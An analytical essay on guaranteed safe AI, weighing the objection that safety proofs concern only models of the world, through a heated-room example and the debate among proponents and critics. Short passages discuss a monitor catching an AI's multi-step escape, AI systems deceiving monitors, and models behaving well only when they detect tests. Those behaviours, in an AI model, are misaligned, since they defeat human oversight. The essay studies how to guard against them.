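# Guaranteed safe AI and the objection that proofs concern only models

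## The proposal and the objection

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for using mathematics to control advanced AI systems. An output, such as a plan, a program or a command to a machine, takes effect only after a separate procedure has checked it against a mathematical model of the world and a written definition of safety. Supporters include the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Critics object that a proof that an output is safe applies only to the model, that the model always differs from the world, and that the result therefore should not be called a guarantee.

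The proposals arose from dissatisfaction with testing. Developers mostly look for unsafe behaviour by trying a system out and having testers attack it, but these tests can miss problems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the position paper that named this family of proposals, points out that ChatGPT was evaluated for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. It also gives the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in. The car's failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. The estimate may no longer hold if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars.

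### What a proof covers

A formal proof is a list of statements in a precise symbolic language. Each statement either is an assumption or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. To prove something about a system, such as a computer program or a heating system, an engineer must first describe the system in that language. Formal verification is the branch of computer science that produces such proofs, mostly about software and chips.

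Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, while a checker only has to go through the steps of one proof once. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) mentions a 300-line Python checker that can handle any proof in standard set theory, on which nearly all of mathematics can be built. The ease of checking matters for AI safety because it lets people use a proof written by a powerful AI system they don't trust. A small program they do trust can check the resulting proof certificate (the record of the proof) and reject it if any step fails. If that program is correct, it will not accept a false theorem, however intelligent the AI system is.

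### The three parts

Dalrymple and colleagues build their guarantee from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. A controller that must keep a room below 25 °C illustrates how these fit together.

The world model is a mathematical description of what could happen as a result of the controller's output. Suppose the controller reads the temperature once a minute and switches a heater on or off. The temperature rises by 0.5 degrees over the next minute if the heater is on and falls by 0.2 degrees if it is off. The room starts at 20 °C. The safety specification is the formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. In this example, the temperature must be below 25 °C at every minute. The controller turns the heater on at 24 °C or less and off above that.

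The verifier now has to prove that this rule meets the specification according to the world model. It can do so by proving a slightly stronger claim, that the temperature never exceeds 24.5 °C. This is true at the start. Each minute after that, there are two cases. If the temperature is 24 °C or less, the heater adds half a degree, which gives 24.5 °C at most. If it is between 24 and 24.5 °C, the heater is off and the room cools. Either way the next reading is also 24.5 °C or less, so the claim holds for every later minute, which no finite amount of testing could establish.

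But suppose sunlight through a window adds 0.6 degrees a minute. With the heater off, the room now warms by 0.4 degrees a minute instead of cooling by 0.2, and from 24.5 °C it passes the limit in two minutes. Every step of the proof is still correct, but the world model it relies on left out the window.

Leaving out the world model to avoid this problem would limit the verifier to checking relations between a system's inputs and outputs, as Dalrymple and colleagues explain, while people mostly care about outcomes. In the example, an engineer with no model of the room can still prove that the controller sends the "off" signal whenever the reading is above 24 °C, but needs some physics to prove anything about how warm the room will be.

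Their definition of a guaranteed safe system therefore has three requirements. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee with respect to the world model, and this guarantee may be a full proof or one of several weaker assurances. The world model should cover all future effects of the AI system that bear on the specification, conservatively if feasible. The definition does not restrict how the AI system itself works, so a neural network that nobody can interpret may propose the heating schedule as long as the verifier can check the schedule.

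### The objection as an argument

The case of the window generalises. Written out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. A proof derives conclusions from premises, and the derivation gives no assurance where the premises are false.
2. In a safety proof, the premises describe a model of the AI system and its surroundings.
3. Every model of a physical or social system leaves something out.
4. So a proof that the system is safe in the model does not guarantee that it will be safe in the world.

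The argument has a weak form and a strong form, and people on both sides sometimes shift from one to the other. The weak form is that the guarantee is conditional: if the room warms and cools as the model describes, it stays below 25 °C. Steps 1 and 2 already establish this, and it would be odd to deny it. An engineer's calculation that a bridge will carry a given load is conditional in the same way.

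The four steps do not establish the strong form of the objection, that no meaningful guarantee about outcomes can result. Step 3 is true, but most omissions, such as the colour of the room's walls, do no harm. To reach the strong form, a critic has to add that some omissions are dangerous in the systems that matter, and that nobody can identify them or bound the damage beforehand. A defender might respond by making the model so permissive that nothing real falls outside it. This risks a vacuous guarantee, one that is true but too weak to permit or rule out anything useful. For example, a model in which the temperature may change by any amount within a minute is certainly true of the room, including the window, but no controller could pass a check against it.

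### How the dispute developed

This kind of doubt predates the current proposals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel, a researcher on artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), who warned that a safety proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. This is probably the least troubling version of the objection. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the best current theories appear to be completely accurate within certain domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those domains.

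The modern debate began in September 2023 with a manifesto by Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, of Beneficial AI Research. They wrote that physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems", and that provable safety is the only path to AGI under human control. They wanted computer chips that would run a program only with a proof that it meets the rules, and similar locks on drones and DNA synthesis machines.

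Part of Tegmark and Omohundro's case rests on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any statement true in every situation compatible with a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since computers have finitely many states, they argue, a safety property without a proof must have a way to fail, and a sufficiently powerful hostile AI may find it. This reasoning is sound for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely. But the axioms for a physical machine include only what somebody thought to write down, and the theorem cannot supply the rest. In a list of research problems at the end of their paper, they call it a key challenge to "quantify and bound errors" when a computation stands in for a physical system.

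The position paper followed in May 2024 and grew out of a workshop in Berkeley. The page *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop* describes the participants as leading AI scientists who had independently converged on this family of approaches. The paper's seventeen authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, but it is more cautious than their manifesto. It gives three answers to the worry that the world may be too complex to model.

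The first reply is that a world model can and should include uncertainty about itself, so that the guarantee weakens when the model is less reliable. The second is that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans, which would be impossible if the world were unpredictable. The third is that the objection applies to every approach to safety, since they all depend on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

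The third answer works well against the weak form of the objection, because the autonomous car's million test miles are also evidence of safety only if the roads stay the same. It works less well against the strong form, because a critic can grant that every method has assumptions and still maintain that only this one is presented as a guarantee. The second answer also has a gap, since an AI system may predict the world well enough to be dangerous even if people have no model that they can read and check.

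### Dickson and the Mars lander

Dickson (2024) published the most detailed criticism, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, on the forum LessWrong on 20 August 2024. The first of its five limitations is close to the strong form of the objection. Dickson predicts that researchers will not obtain strong proofs or formal guarantees about how AI systems behave in the physical world, and that at best they may obtain guarantees about rough approximations of that behaviour over short periods.

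Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed successfully on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool called PropCheck on part of the computer system that guided the landing. Ordinary simulation follows particular runs of a design and can miss states that those runs don't reach. PropCheck explores every possible state, so it can rule out design errors for every legal input, which is a real guarantee.

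However, the guarantee covered only the internal design of the onboard computing. The engineers had no proof about the physical process of landing, the success of the mission, or even whether the program would keep running, since a short circuit or a defective transistor could have stopped it. Dickson adds that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the total failure risk to software. Taken at face value, these numbers mean that perfect software would have lowered the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%.

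The example is good evidence of what engineers do today but weaker evidence of what they could do, because nobody at the laboratory tried and failed to write a formal model of the descent. Dickson's second case, autonomous vehicles, partly addresses this weakness. Companies have invested heavily in these vehicles, lives depend on them, and their engineers use formal methods, yet no car comes with a proof that it will not crash. The sensors are noisy, machine-learned perception adds its own errors, and the car has to plan from the uncertain result. Dickson also quotes work by Sanjit Seshia, one of the position paper's own authors, on how hard it is to model a road when the number of other agents on it may be unknown. If strong guarantees about physical outcomes were close to achievable, one would expect to see them in autonomous vehicles.

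### Four layers

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a short talk that the research organisation FAR.AI put online in October, came to the matter from software testing. Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool with something like a million users, and likes formal verification but thinks that many papers overclaim for it. The talk distinguishes four layers. A *property* is something that should always or never be true. A *specification* describes what the system does. The *implementation* actually does it. Below them all is *reality*, the layer people care about. (A "specification" in this scheme is a description of the system's behaviour, whereas the safety specification of Dalrymple and colleagues is closer to a property.)

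Each gap between neighbouring layers is a substantial difficulty for formal methods, and the heated room has all of them. The property is that the room stays below 25 °C, and the specification is the rule for the heater. There would be a gap between the two if the engineer had set the threshold at 24.8 °C, because the controller could then follow its rule exactly and still heat the room to 25.3 °C. If the programmer types "greater than" instead of "less than", the implementation departs from the specification. If the heater's switch sticks, the room is too hot even though the program is correct.

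Formal verification works best on the middle gap, between specification and implementation, which lies inside the computer. The three-part architecture is meant to extend verification beyond the computer by including a description of reality in the proof. Hatfield-Dodds replies that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody must still show that the world model matches the world closely enough, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather that effort went directly into identifying the threats.

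Moving a problem can still be progress. Anyone with a thermometer can easily measure how fast the heater warms the room, and the measurement remains useful for later controllers. It is much less clear how far this applies to power grids, let alone to people.

### What both sides accept

Nora Ammann, another of the position paper's authors, answered both critics on 31 January 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann (2025) does not speak for the other authors, and argues only that the approach is worth serious investment, not that it is sure to succeed. Ammann concedes the central point, writing "Yes, GSAI guarantees are about a model of the world," and adds that no such model is a perfect representation. Ammann also largely agrees with another of Hatfield-Dodds's complaints, that the inner workings of large neural networks are intractable to reason about, but responds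 that the guarantees were never meant to be about those workings.

In a comment below the reply, Omohundro reversed the talk's argument. He said that although proofs do not make safety easy, a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and powerful AI systems are likely to find the flaw. He added that every engineering discipline already handles the world's complexity with simplified models and design rules. The first point is a reason to want proofs, but it does not address the critics' question of how much a proof delivers once obtained. The second does, but its force depends on whether the simplified models that work for chips can also work where a capable AI system acts among people.

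Nobody in this exchange disputes the weak form of the objection, but they disagree about what follows from it. Ammann holds that an inexact model can support a conservative guarantee about the real system, provided that it allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. Hatfield-Dodds, who had attended the workshop that led to the position paper, called it "risible" to claim that such models are feasible without becoming vacuous, and asked for a demonstration project instead of more papers.

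## What the guarantee claims, and how strong it must be

Whether a demonstration project could satisfy Hatfield-Dodds depends partly on what it would have to prove. Proving that a machine will never cause harm requires a far better world model than proving that it will cause harm in at most one year out of a thousand. Critics and supporters have often had different guarantees in mind, and stating those guarantees explicitly resolves part of their disagreement.

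### The definition

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires a specification that reflects the risk society accepts, a quantitative guarantee from the verifier, and a world model that covers every future effect relevant to the specification. Engineers who can't choose between two models of a room may use both, or a probability distribution over them, and they may do the same with specifications.

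An appendix to the paper states this mathematically. A *policy*, π, is a rule that chooses the system's next action from everything it has observed and done so far. The world model, m, takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification, ψ, assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy and a model. For the heated room, ψ(π, m) could be the lowest probability m allows that the temperature stays below 25 °C all day. The verifier computes or estimates this number, possibly as a range. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible set, such as 0.99 to 1.

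The definition doesn't require the number to be 1, so it allows a system that occasionally fails. The formula also has no term for the real world. Only the worded definition requires the model to cover all relevant effects, so a model of the room that leaves out the window would still satisfy the formula.

So the guarantee's link to reality depends on a condition that no verifier can check, because a verifier compares the system with the model and has no access to the room. People have to establish the condition by measurement and expert review. They also have to decide which effects are relevant, which is hard when they don't know about some of them. Sunlight matters to the specification only because it warms the room, and an engineer who has overlooked this has no reason to list the window. On a strict reading, nobody could be certain that any system meets the definition. The authors seem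 to intend a looser reading, since they add that a world model need not be complete and that the right amount of detail depends on the specification and the context of use.

### Levels of model and levels of proof

The paper grades world models from 0 to 5, according to how much safety they would provide if they worked.

- **Level 0:** there is no world model, and the assumptions about the world remain implicit in the training data and the code.
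- **Level 1:** the model is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect.
- **Level 2:** a machine-learning system generates models of causes and effects, with probabilities attached. People test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that humans have written, such as those in the scientific literature.
- **Level 3:** human experts have fully audited the causal models.
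- **Level 4:** a formal proof shows that the model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics, which means roughly that the model has a counterpart for everything the physics allows.
- **Level 5:** there is no world model because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

A level 5 specification could require the controller to send the "off" signal whenever its reading is above 24 °C, since the program can obey that rule in any weather. One system can also mix levels, with strong models of its sensors and weaker ones of its interactions with people. The guarantee is then only as good as the weakest model the proof relies on.

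The grading looks generous for models that engineers write by hand, such as those behind some aircraft and self-driving car controllers. The authors put these at level 4 or 5, but an engineer's model of a road is usually neither a proved consequence of physics nor a statement about all possible worlds, so level 3 seems more accurate.

The scale for verifiers is longer.

| Level | What the verifier does |
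|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Tests the system ad hoc |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests, so that people can compare systems |
| 3 | Fills test templates with random values to cover more cases |
| 4 | Attacks the system automatically, adapting each input to earlier responses |
| 5 | Attacks the system automatically and also uses its internal states |
| 6 | Samples so that it would cover every possible input if it ran forever |
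| 7 | Samples with the same eventual coverage, using internal states to start where trouble seems likeliest |
| 8 | Also calculates how much it has left uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | Proves that the probability of failure is at most some number, which may be 0 |
| 10 | Gives such a proof in a form short enough for people to read, understand and check |

The authors divide each scale into approaches that belong to the family, those that may qualify or come close, and those that don't qualify. Much of this division follows from the definition. Verifiers at levels 0 to 5 don't meet it because they supply no proof, bound or promise of convergence. Levels 6 and 7 offer an asymptotic guarantee (one about what happens in the limit of unlimited computation), which the definition lists as acceptable. On the world-model scale, level 0 fails because the guarantee must come from a model or hold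 in every world. Level 1 fits badly with the authors' wish that people be able to understand the model they rely on.

For *strong* guarantees, however, Dalrymple and colleagues require a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10, because people have to decide on a particular date whether to switch a system on. A level 7 verifier would eventually find every failure, but its users can't tell on a given date how many it has yet to find. At level 8 they know how much remains unchecked, and at level 9 they have an upper bound on the probability of failure in the model. Level 10 adds human understanding but hardly any certainty, because a short trusted program can check a level 9 proof certificate even if no person could follow it.

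In 2024 the authors conceded that such guarantees took a lot of specialised labour even for simple properties of software. AI systems have since become much better at producing them. But better proving only moves a system up the verifier scale, and the objection that proofs concern only models is about the scale for world models. If the model of a room omits a window, a level 10 proof is as wrong about the real room as a level 9 proof.

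### Three kinds of proof

Ammann complains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that critics see only two options, complete certainty and mere estimates. Ammann distinguishes yes-or-no proofs, proofs of a bound on a probability, and proofs that a calculation converges to the right answer.

A yes-or-no proof establishes that a statement is true in the model. Ammann's example is the statement that two subsystems will never operate at the same time. The proof that the heated room never exceeds 24.5 °C is also of this kind.

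A proved bound shows that a probability is no higher than some value, for example that a component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15 °C while it operates. In the heated room, suppose the heater's switch has a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 of sticking in any given minute. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their probabilities. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the probability that the switch sticks at some point during the day is at most 1,440/100,000, or 1.44%. If it doesn't stick, the earlier proof applies, so the room has at least a 98.56% chance of staying below 25 °C all day. This argument is as rigorous as the yes-or-no proof, though its conclusion allows for some chance of failure.

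A proof of convergence is weaker. Suppose the model of the room includes too many combinations of weather, open doors and visitors to check them all. A program can instead simulate random days from the model and calculate the share on which the room overheats. Mathematicians can prove that this share approaches the probability in the model as the number of simulated days grows. But if the room overheats on one day in 10,000, a run of 1,000 simulated days has about a 90% chance of containing no failure, in which case the program will report a risk of zero.

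Ammann acknowledges that one can't trust any particular estimate of this kind, since the calculation may have missed some type of failure, but says that trust should at least grow steadily with computing power. More computing power does cover more cases, but it doesn't always make the estimate more accurate. If the first overheated day is day 1,001, the estimate jumps from zero to about 0.1%, which is ten times the true rate.

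A statement about finite samples is more helpful. If the true daily risk of failure were 0.3% or more, the probability of 1,000 independent days without a failure would be at most about 5%. An engineer who sees such a run can therefore put the risk below 0.3% with 95% confidence. This is roughly the step from level 6 to level 8, from a guarantee about the distant future to one an engineer can use now.

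### Does anything short of near-certainty help?

Dickson's essay interpreted the proponents as promising a 0% failure rate. In a comment on the essay, the computer scientist Agustín Martínez Suñe objected that this was inaccurate and unfair to the position paper. Under that paper's framework, a specification may include probabilities of harmful outcomes, and a verifier qualifies even if it only computes a probability bound with a known rate of convergence. Dickson replied that the interpretation came from Tegmark and Omohundro, whose manifesto describes people being sure that an AI will never lie, escape or invent a bioweapon, and hardly mentions probability before its list of open problems.

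Both describe a real text correctly. The manifesto promises certainty, while the position paper, which Tegmark and Omohundro also signed, calls for a number. But Dickson wrongly attributed the manifesto's standard to nearly everyone in the field.

Dickson also made a smaller mistake, remarking that even verifier level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, technically counts as guaranteed safe under the paper's definition. The first sentence of that definition requires a quantitative guarantee, and Dalrymple and colleagues state that some of the approaches on their scales do not qualify. They included the low levels for comparison. The mistake matters somewhat because Dickson went on to predict that work at the lower levels would look much like existing safety methods. The prediction is correct, but it describes those existing methods and is not a criticism of guaranteed safe AI.

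The rest of Dickson's reply is harder to dismiss. Dickson argued that even if the definition allows weaker guarantees, only those very close to 100% are interesting for the threats that motivate the programme. A DNA synthesis machine that produces a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is not safe enough when one failure could be catastrophic and someone may be trying to cause it. Dickson pointed out that the position paper itself warns of adversaries who are better than testers at finding dangerous inputs. Dickson added that a guarantee with 50% confidence would probably require nearly as much modelling as one with 100%, and invited readers to supply counterexamples to either claim.

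The claim about near-certainty is largely right for anything that people use many times. If each forbidden order independently has a 1% chance of getting through, someone who places 100 such orders has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The risk can be higher if the machine always misses the same 1% of dangerous sequences, because an adversary who learns which ones it misses will succeed every time.

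But near-certainty still allows a failure rate above zero. According to figures cited by Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. People are willing to cross bridges with a failure rate that low. They might reasonably demand a lower rate for a technology that could kill everybody, but that would still be a numerical limit, which the position paper's framework can express.

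A weak guarantee can also be worth having. Suppose an AI system could only escape its developer's control by completing ten separate steps, and a monitor provably has at least a 50% chance of catching each step, whatever happened on the earlier ones. The chance of getting through all ten is then less than 1 in 1,000. This answers Dickson's request for a probabilistic guarantee that is far from 100% and still interesting. But the calculation depends on the 50% holding whatever happened on earlier steps, and a system that learns how to deceive the monitor once may be able to do it ten times.

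Dickson's claim about modelling effort is false as a general statement. Suppose an engineer knows only that the room spends six minutes a day above 25 °C on average. That number alone gives a 50% guarantee, because if the room were too warm for twelve minutes or more on over half of all days, the average would be higher than six. To show that such days are rarer than 1 in 100, the engineer would have to learn much more about what makes the room overheat. Similarly, a measured failure rate for the sticking switch is enough for the bound of 1.44%, but certainty would require a perfect account of the switch.

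Both examples depend on past data about the thing that might go wrong. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there is no average to start from. If the modellers don't know all the ways an AI system might escape, and can't limit the probability of the ways they have missed, the lowest upper bound they can prove on the probability of escape is 100%. Most of the work is finding the escape routes and showing that the list is complete, and a 50% guarantee needs this almost as much as a 99.9% one. The claim is plausible for loss of control, the case Dickson cared about most.

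### What Gödel's theorem does not provide

Omohundro expects proofs to be available because, as he wrote in the discussion below Dickson's essay, Gödel's completeness theorem means that any safety property that actually holds for a system has a formal proof. If he is right, a safe system always has a proof of its safety, even if nobody has found it yet.

But the theorem guarantees proofs only for statements that are true in every situation that fits the axioms. Omohundro's version requires only that a statement "actually holds for a system", meaning that it is true in the one real situation.

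The heated room illustrates the difference. Suppose the real room has a north-facing window that lets in hardly any sun, so the room never gets too warm. If the axioms mention a window but leave its direction open, they also fit a south-facing room that overheats. The real room is then safe, but no proof of its safety exists from these axioms. In the opposite case, the axioms leave out a window that lets in a lot of sun, and a proof of safety exists even though the room is unsafe. The remedy in both cases is to inspect the window.

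Even when the axioms describe a machine completely, the theorem sets no limit on the length of the proof. A device with 300 bits of memory has 2^300 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A proof that had to check each state separately would exist mathematically but be useless in practice.

Omohundro made a better argument in the same discussion, without relying on Gödel. Engineers can design a system so that its safety is easy to prove, just as the heating controller has a simple rule partly because simple rules are easy to check. This is good advice for software and hardware, but it helps less with the surroundings, which nobody designed to be easy to verify.

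### Stated and unstated assumptions

The proponents' most general defence is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. Ammann writes in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that, short of a full solution to the problem of giving AI systems the right goals, it isn't clear that guaranteed safe AI needs more assumptions than its rivals, or more contentious ones. Dalrymple and colleagues make the stronger argument that if nobody can build a world model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets some specification, then it is presumably impossible to ensure this by any means.

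That inference is too quick, because a test fleet of autonomous cars can produce good evidence about accident rates without anyone having modelled the other drivers. The evidence does depend on the roads staying much as they were, but this single assumption can hold even if nobody understands why drivers behave as they do. "Ensure" may be too strong a word for what test miles provide, and also for what a world model provides.

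Writing assumptions down is useful because other people can then question them. According to the position paper, developers in other dangerous industries must list the premises from which they conclude that a system is safe enough, and regulators can challenge each one. If one premise is that the room cools by 0.2 degrees a minute with the heater off, an outside physicist can ask who measured this and in what season.

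However, a model makes explicit only what the people who build it put in, and they rarely write down the assumption that nothing else matters. The model of the room includes cooling but doesn't state that there is no sunlight. The physicist finds the omission only by asking what else might heat the room, and nothing in the proof leads her to ask, because the proof is valid even though the model leaves out the window.

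This is the best case for the alternative that Hatfield-Dodds prefers. Besides objecting that the architecture only moves the problem, Hatfield-Dodds suggests in the talk spending the time on threat modelling directly, by asking what people are worried about and why each worry would or wouldn't turn out to be a problem. Someone who did that for the heated room would probably have thought of the sun. A written list of threats can also include dangers that nobody knows how to formalise, such as an AI system that talks its operators into something.

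Listing threats and building a formal world model overlap more than the dispute suggests. In one worked example from Dalrymple and colleagues, on translating software between programming languages, the world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a threat model of what an attacker can and can't do. The threats have to be listed first in any case, so the remaining dispute is over whether the list is worth formalising.

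A proof attempt sometimes clearly reveals problems that a list of worries would not. For example, it shows at once that a threshold of 24.8 °C lets the room reach 25.3 °C. With thousands of interacting cases, people reading a list will miss combinations that a verifier catches. The proponents also expect proofs to take less work with repetition, since developers can reuse an old specification and world model for new AI systems but have to repeat a good set of tests for each one. But if the likeliest cause of disaster is a threat that nobody thought of, an extra month is better spent on the list than on the proof. Hatfield-Dodds seems to be right about that case, and it may well be the common one for AI systems with a wide range of action.

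### Testing as it stands in 2026

The comparison also depends on how good the rival methods are, and here the proponents have a strong argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August by the company behind the Claude models, shows what a leading developer can currently offer. Its section on misalignment (AI systems acting on aims their developers did not intend) is a structured argument with numbered claims, which it grades in words. It rates models as "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, unknown severe and pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from some other kinds of misalignment as "likely to be mitigated". One claim is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient.

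Guaranteed safe AI is not the only approach that states its assumptions. Anthropic's risk report also lists ways its argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The 2024 position paper raised a similar worry, that testing would struggle to rule out a system that behaves well only when it detects a test. But the risk report has neither a number that follows from its premises nor a procedure a sceptic could use to check the step from premises to conclusion.

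Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the argument in October for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

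The tests behind such a report belong mostly at levels 1 to 5 of the verifier scale, where finding no problems may mean that the system is safe or that the testers missed something.

Giving evaluators wider access does not make such evidence easy for the public to check. METR's evaluators had extensive access to private data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR also found it plausible that those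 models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, so even well-informed readers could disagree about whether a warning was due.

A proof certificate would avoid part of this problem, because anyone can run the checker and get the same answer. Ammann adds that cryptographic methods can let a party verify a claim without seeing the confidential data behind it. For instance, a company might prove to a rival or a government that a computing cluster stayed under an agreed limit during training.

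But METR's doubts and a proof's certainty concern different questions, so comparing them would be unfair. To prove that the risk from misalignment inside Anthropic is low, someone would need a world model of the company, including its staff, code, monitoring and AI systems, and no such model exists. If the model were kept secret, cryptography could still show that a proof about it is valid, but outsiders who couldn't read the model couldn't judge whether it matches the world. They would have to rely on someone with privileged access, as they now rely on METR.

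### The word "guarantee"

Some supporters are uneasy about the name. In the discussion below Ammann's reply, a commenter who works on guaranteed safe AI described it as supplying some layers of Swiss cheese. In this image from the study of accidents, every layer of protection has holes, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. The commenter added that if people agree with that description, "guaranteed safe" is a misnomer, because nobody associates the word "guarantee" with Swiss cheese. Another participant didn't recognise the description. A third suggested as a compromise that the whole portfolio of safety methods might be Swiss cheese even if this method isn't.

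The compromise doesn't quite work, because a layer with a conditional guarantee offers no guarantee when its condition fails. Dalrymple and colleagues plan for this. They recommend several layers of protection, along with a run-time monitor and a backup controller in case the world model is inaccurate. Hatfield-Dodds thought the monitoring an excellent idea, but commented that it would be entirely pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That objection is fair against the manifesto, but it doesn't apply to the position paper, in which the monitor checks the condition on which the guarantee depends.

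Hatfield-Dodds made a related complaint that should worry proponents more. Advocates present the approach as suited to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when they discuss importance. Hatfield-Dodds allows that these are often different advocates, but the name makes the two claims easy to conflate, because a guarantee about an electrical grid and one about a superhuman AI sound like the same thing.

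Computer scientists routinely use "guarantee" for claims that hold only under stated assumptions, and few of them would be misled by it. The broader literature is moving towards their usage. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes systems that meet their specification only with some guaranteed probability under the heading "guaranteed safety by design". Politicians and customers are more likely to hear an unconditional promise. "At most a 1% chance of failure per year, provided the grid behaves as the model describes" is a clumsier label, but a regulator who reads it knows to ask whether the grid does behave that way.

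## Models that allow more than the world does

A power grid probably won't behave as its model describes if the model predicts an exact voltage for every line, but it may if the model gives only a highest and a lowest voltage. Ammann's main reply to the objection relies on models of this looser kind. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that specifies only that a temperature will be less than 50. Such a model can be correct even if nobody can predict the exact temperature.

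A model is a *sound over-approximation* if it allows everything the real system can do. It may also allow behaviour that never happens.

### Proving safety for every possibility

An engineer using such a model replaces each exact prediction with a set of possible outcomes. The verifier must then prove that every outcome in the set is acceptable. If the real outcome is in the set, it is acceptable too, so nobody needs to predict which one will occur.

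Suppose a drying room for timber must stay at or below 50 °C. The heater in the earlier example added exactly half a degree a minute, but this heater's effect varies with the weather and the amount of wood, so the engineer writes down ranges. In each one-minute step, the temperature rises by 0.5 to 4 degrees if the heater is on and falls by 0.5 to 3 degrees if it is off. The model allows every value in these ranges but assigns them no probabilities. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism.

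The controller heats only when the temperature is 46 °C or less. If it heats, the next temperature is at most 46 + 4 = 50 °C. If the room is between 46 and 50 °C, the heater is off and the next temperature is at most 50 − 0.5 = 49.5 °C. Either way, the room is still within the limit a minute later. The same argument applies to each following minute, so the limit holds forever.

This proof covers infinitely many temperature histories, including some that no real room would produce. The extra histories don't weaken the proof, but they restrict which controllers can pass the check. Suppose the heater always adds exactly one degree. A controller could heat the room once, measure the rise, and from then on heat at any temperature up to 49 °C. This would be safe in the real room but would fail the check, because in the model a heater that added one degree in the last minute may add four in the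 next. The drying room therefore has to be kept cooler than it would be with a tighter model.

### The condition in symbols

In a footnote to their position paper, Dalrymple and colleagues state when a simplified model counts as a sound abstraction of a physical system:

f # a ⪯ a # g

Here f is the real dynamics, which take the system from one complete state to the next. The relation a links each complete state to the simplified descriptions that fit it, and g is the model's dynamics, which lead from one simplified description to the next. The sign # means "followed by", and ⪯ can be read as "is covered by". The left side is a real step followed by simplification, and the right side is simplification followed by a step of the model. The condition requires the model to allow every description that fits the system after a real step.

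For the drying room, a complete state would include the position of every air molecule, while the simplified description might be the temperature to within a whole degree. Suppose the room is at 45.3 °C with the heater on, and a minute later it is at 47.5 °C. The description that fits the result is "between 47 and 48". In the model, the starting description is "between 45 and 46", and adding 0.5 to 4 degrees gives anything from 45.5 to 50 °C. "Between 47 and 48" is therefore among the descriptions the model allows. If the room had reached 51 °C, the abstraction would have been unsound. (In the footnote, f and g yield probability distributions over next states, so the full condition compares distributions, but the idea is the same.)

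The condition is useful because it concerns only a single step. If it holds in every state, the model covers the system after one step, therefore after two, and so on for as long as the system runs. The difficulty is knowing f. A machine can check the condition for a computer program, because f is the program itself, but for a room, f is whatever the room actually does, which nobody has written down.

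Some specifications need less than this condition. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) compare conditions of different strictness in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*. The weakest, called reachset conformance, requires only that the real output at each moment is among those the model allows at that moment. That is enough for "never above 50 °C", but a rule about sequences, such as "any reading above 49 °C is followed by a lower one within five minutes", requires a model that can reproduce whole histories. The strictest condition they consider also requires the model to reproduce the system's internal states, and it is the closest to the one in the footnote.

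Their example of the difference is a pendulum at rest that gets one small push, to the left or to the right. At each of the next two moments it may be on either side. A check that treats each moment separately therefore allows the history "left, then right", which a single push can't produce.

### What a proof needs to know about the start

Dickson argues that guarantees about the physical world would need detailed and complete data about the initial state of every relevant part of it. Ammann replies that a model needs such data to make exact predictions, but that it is often enough to show that some quantity will stay below a limit, which takes far less information.

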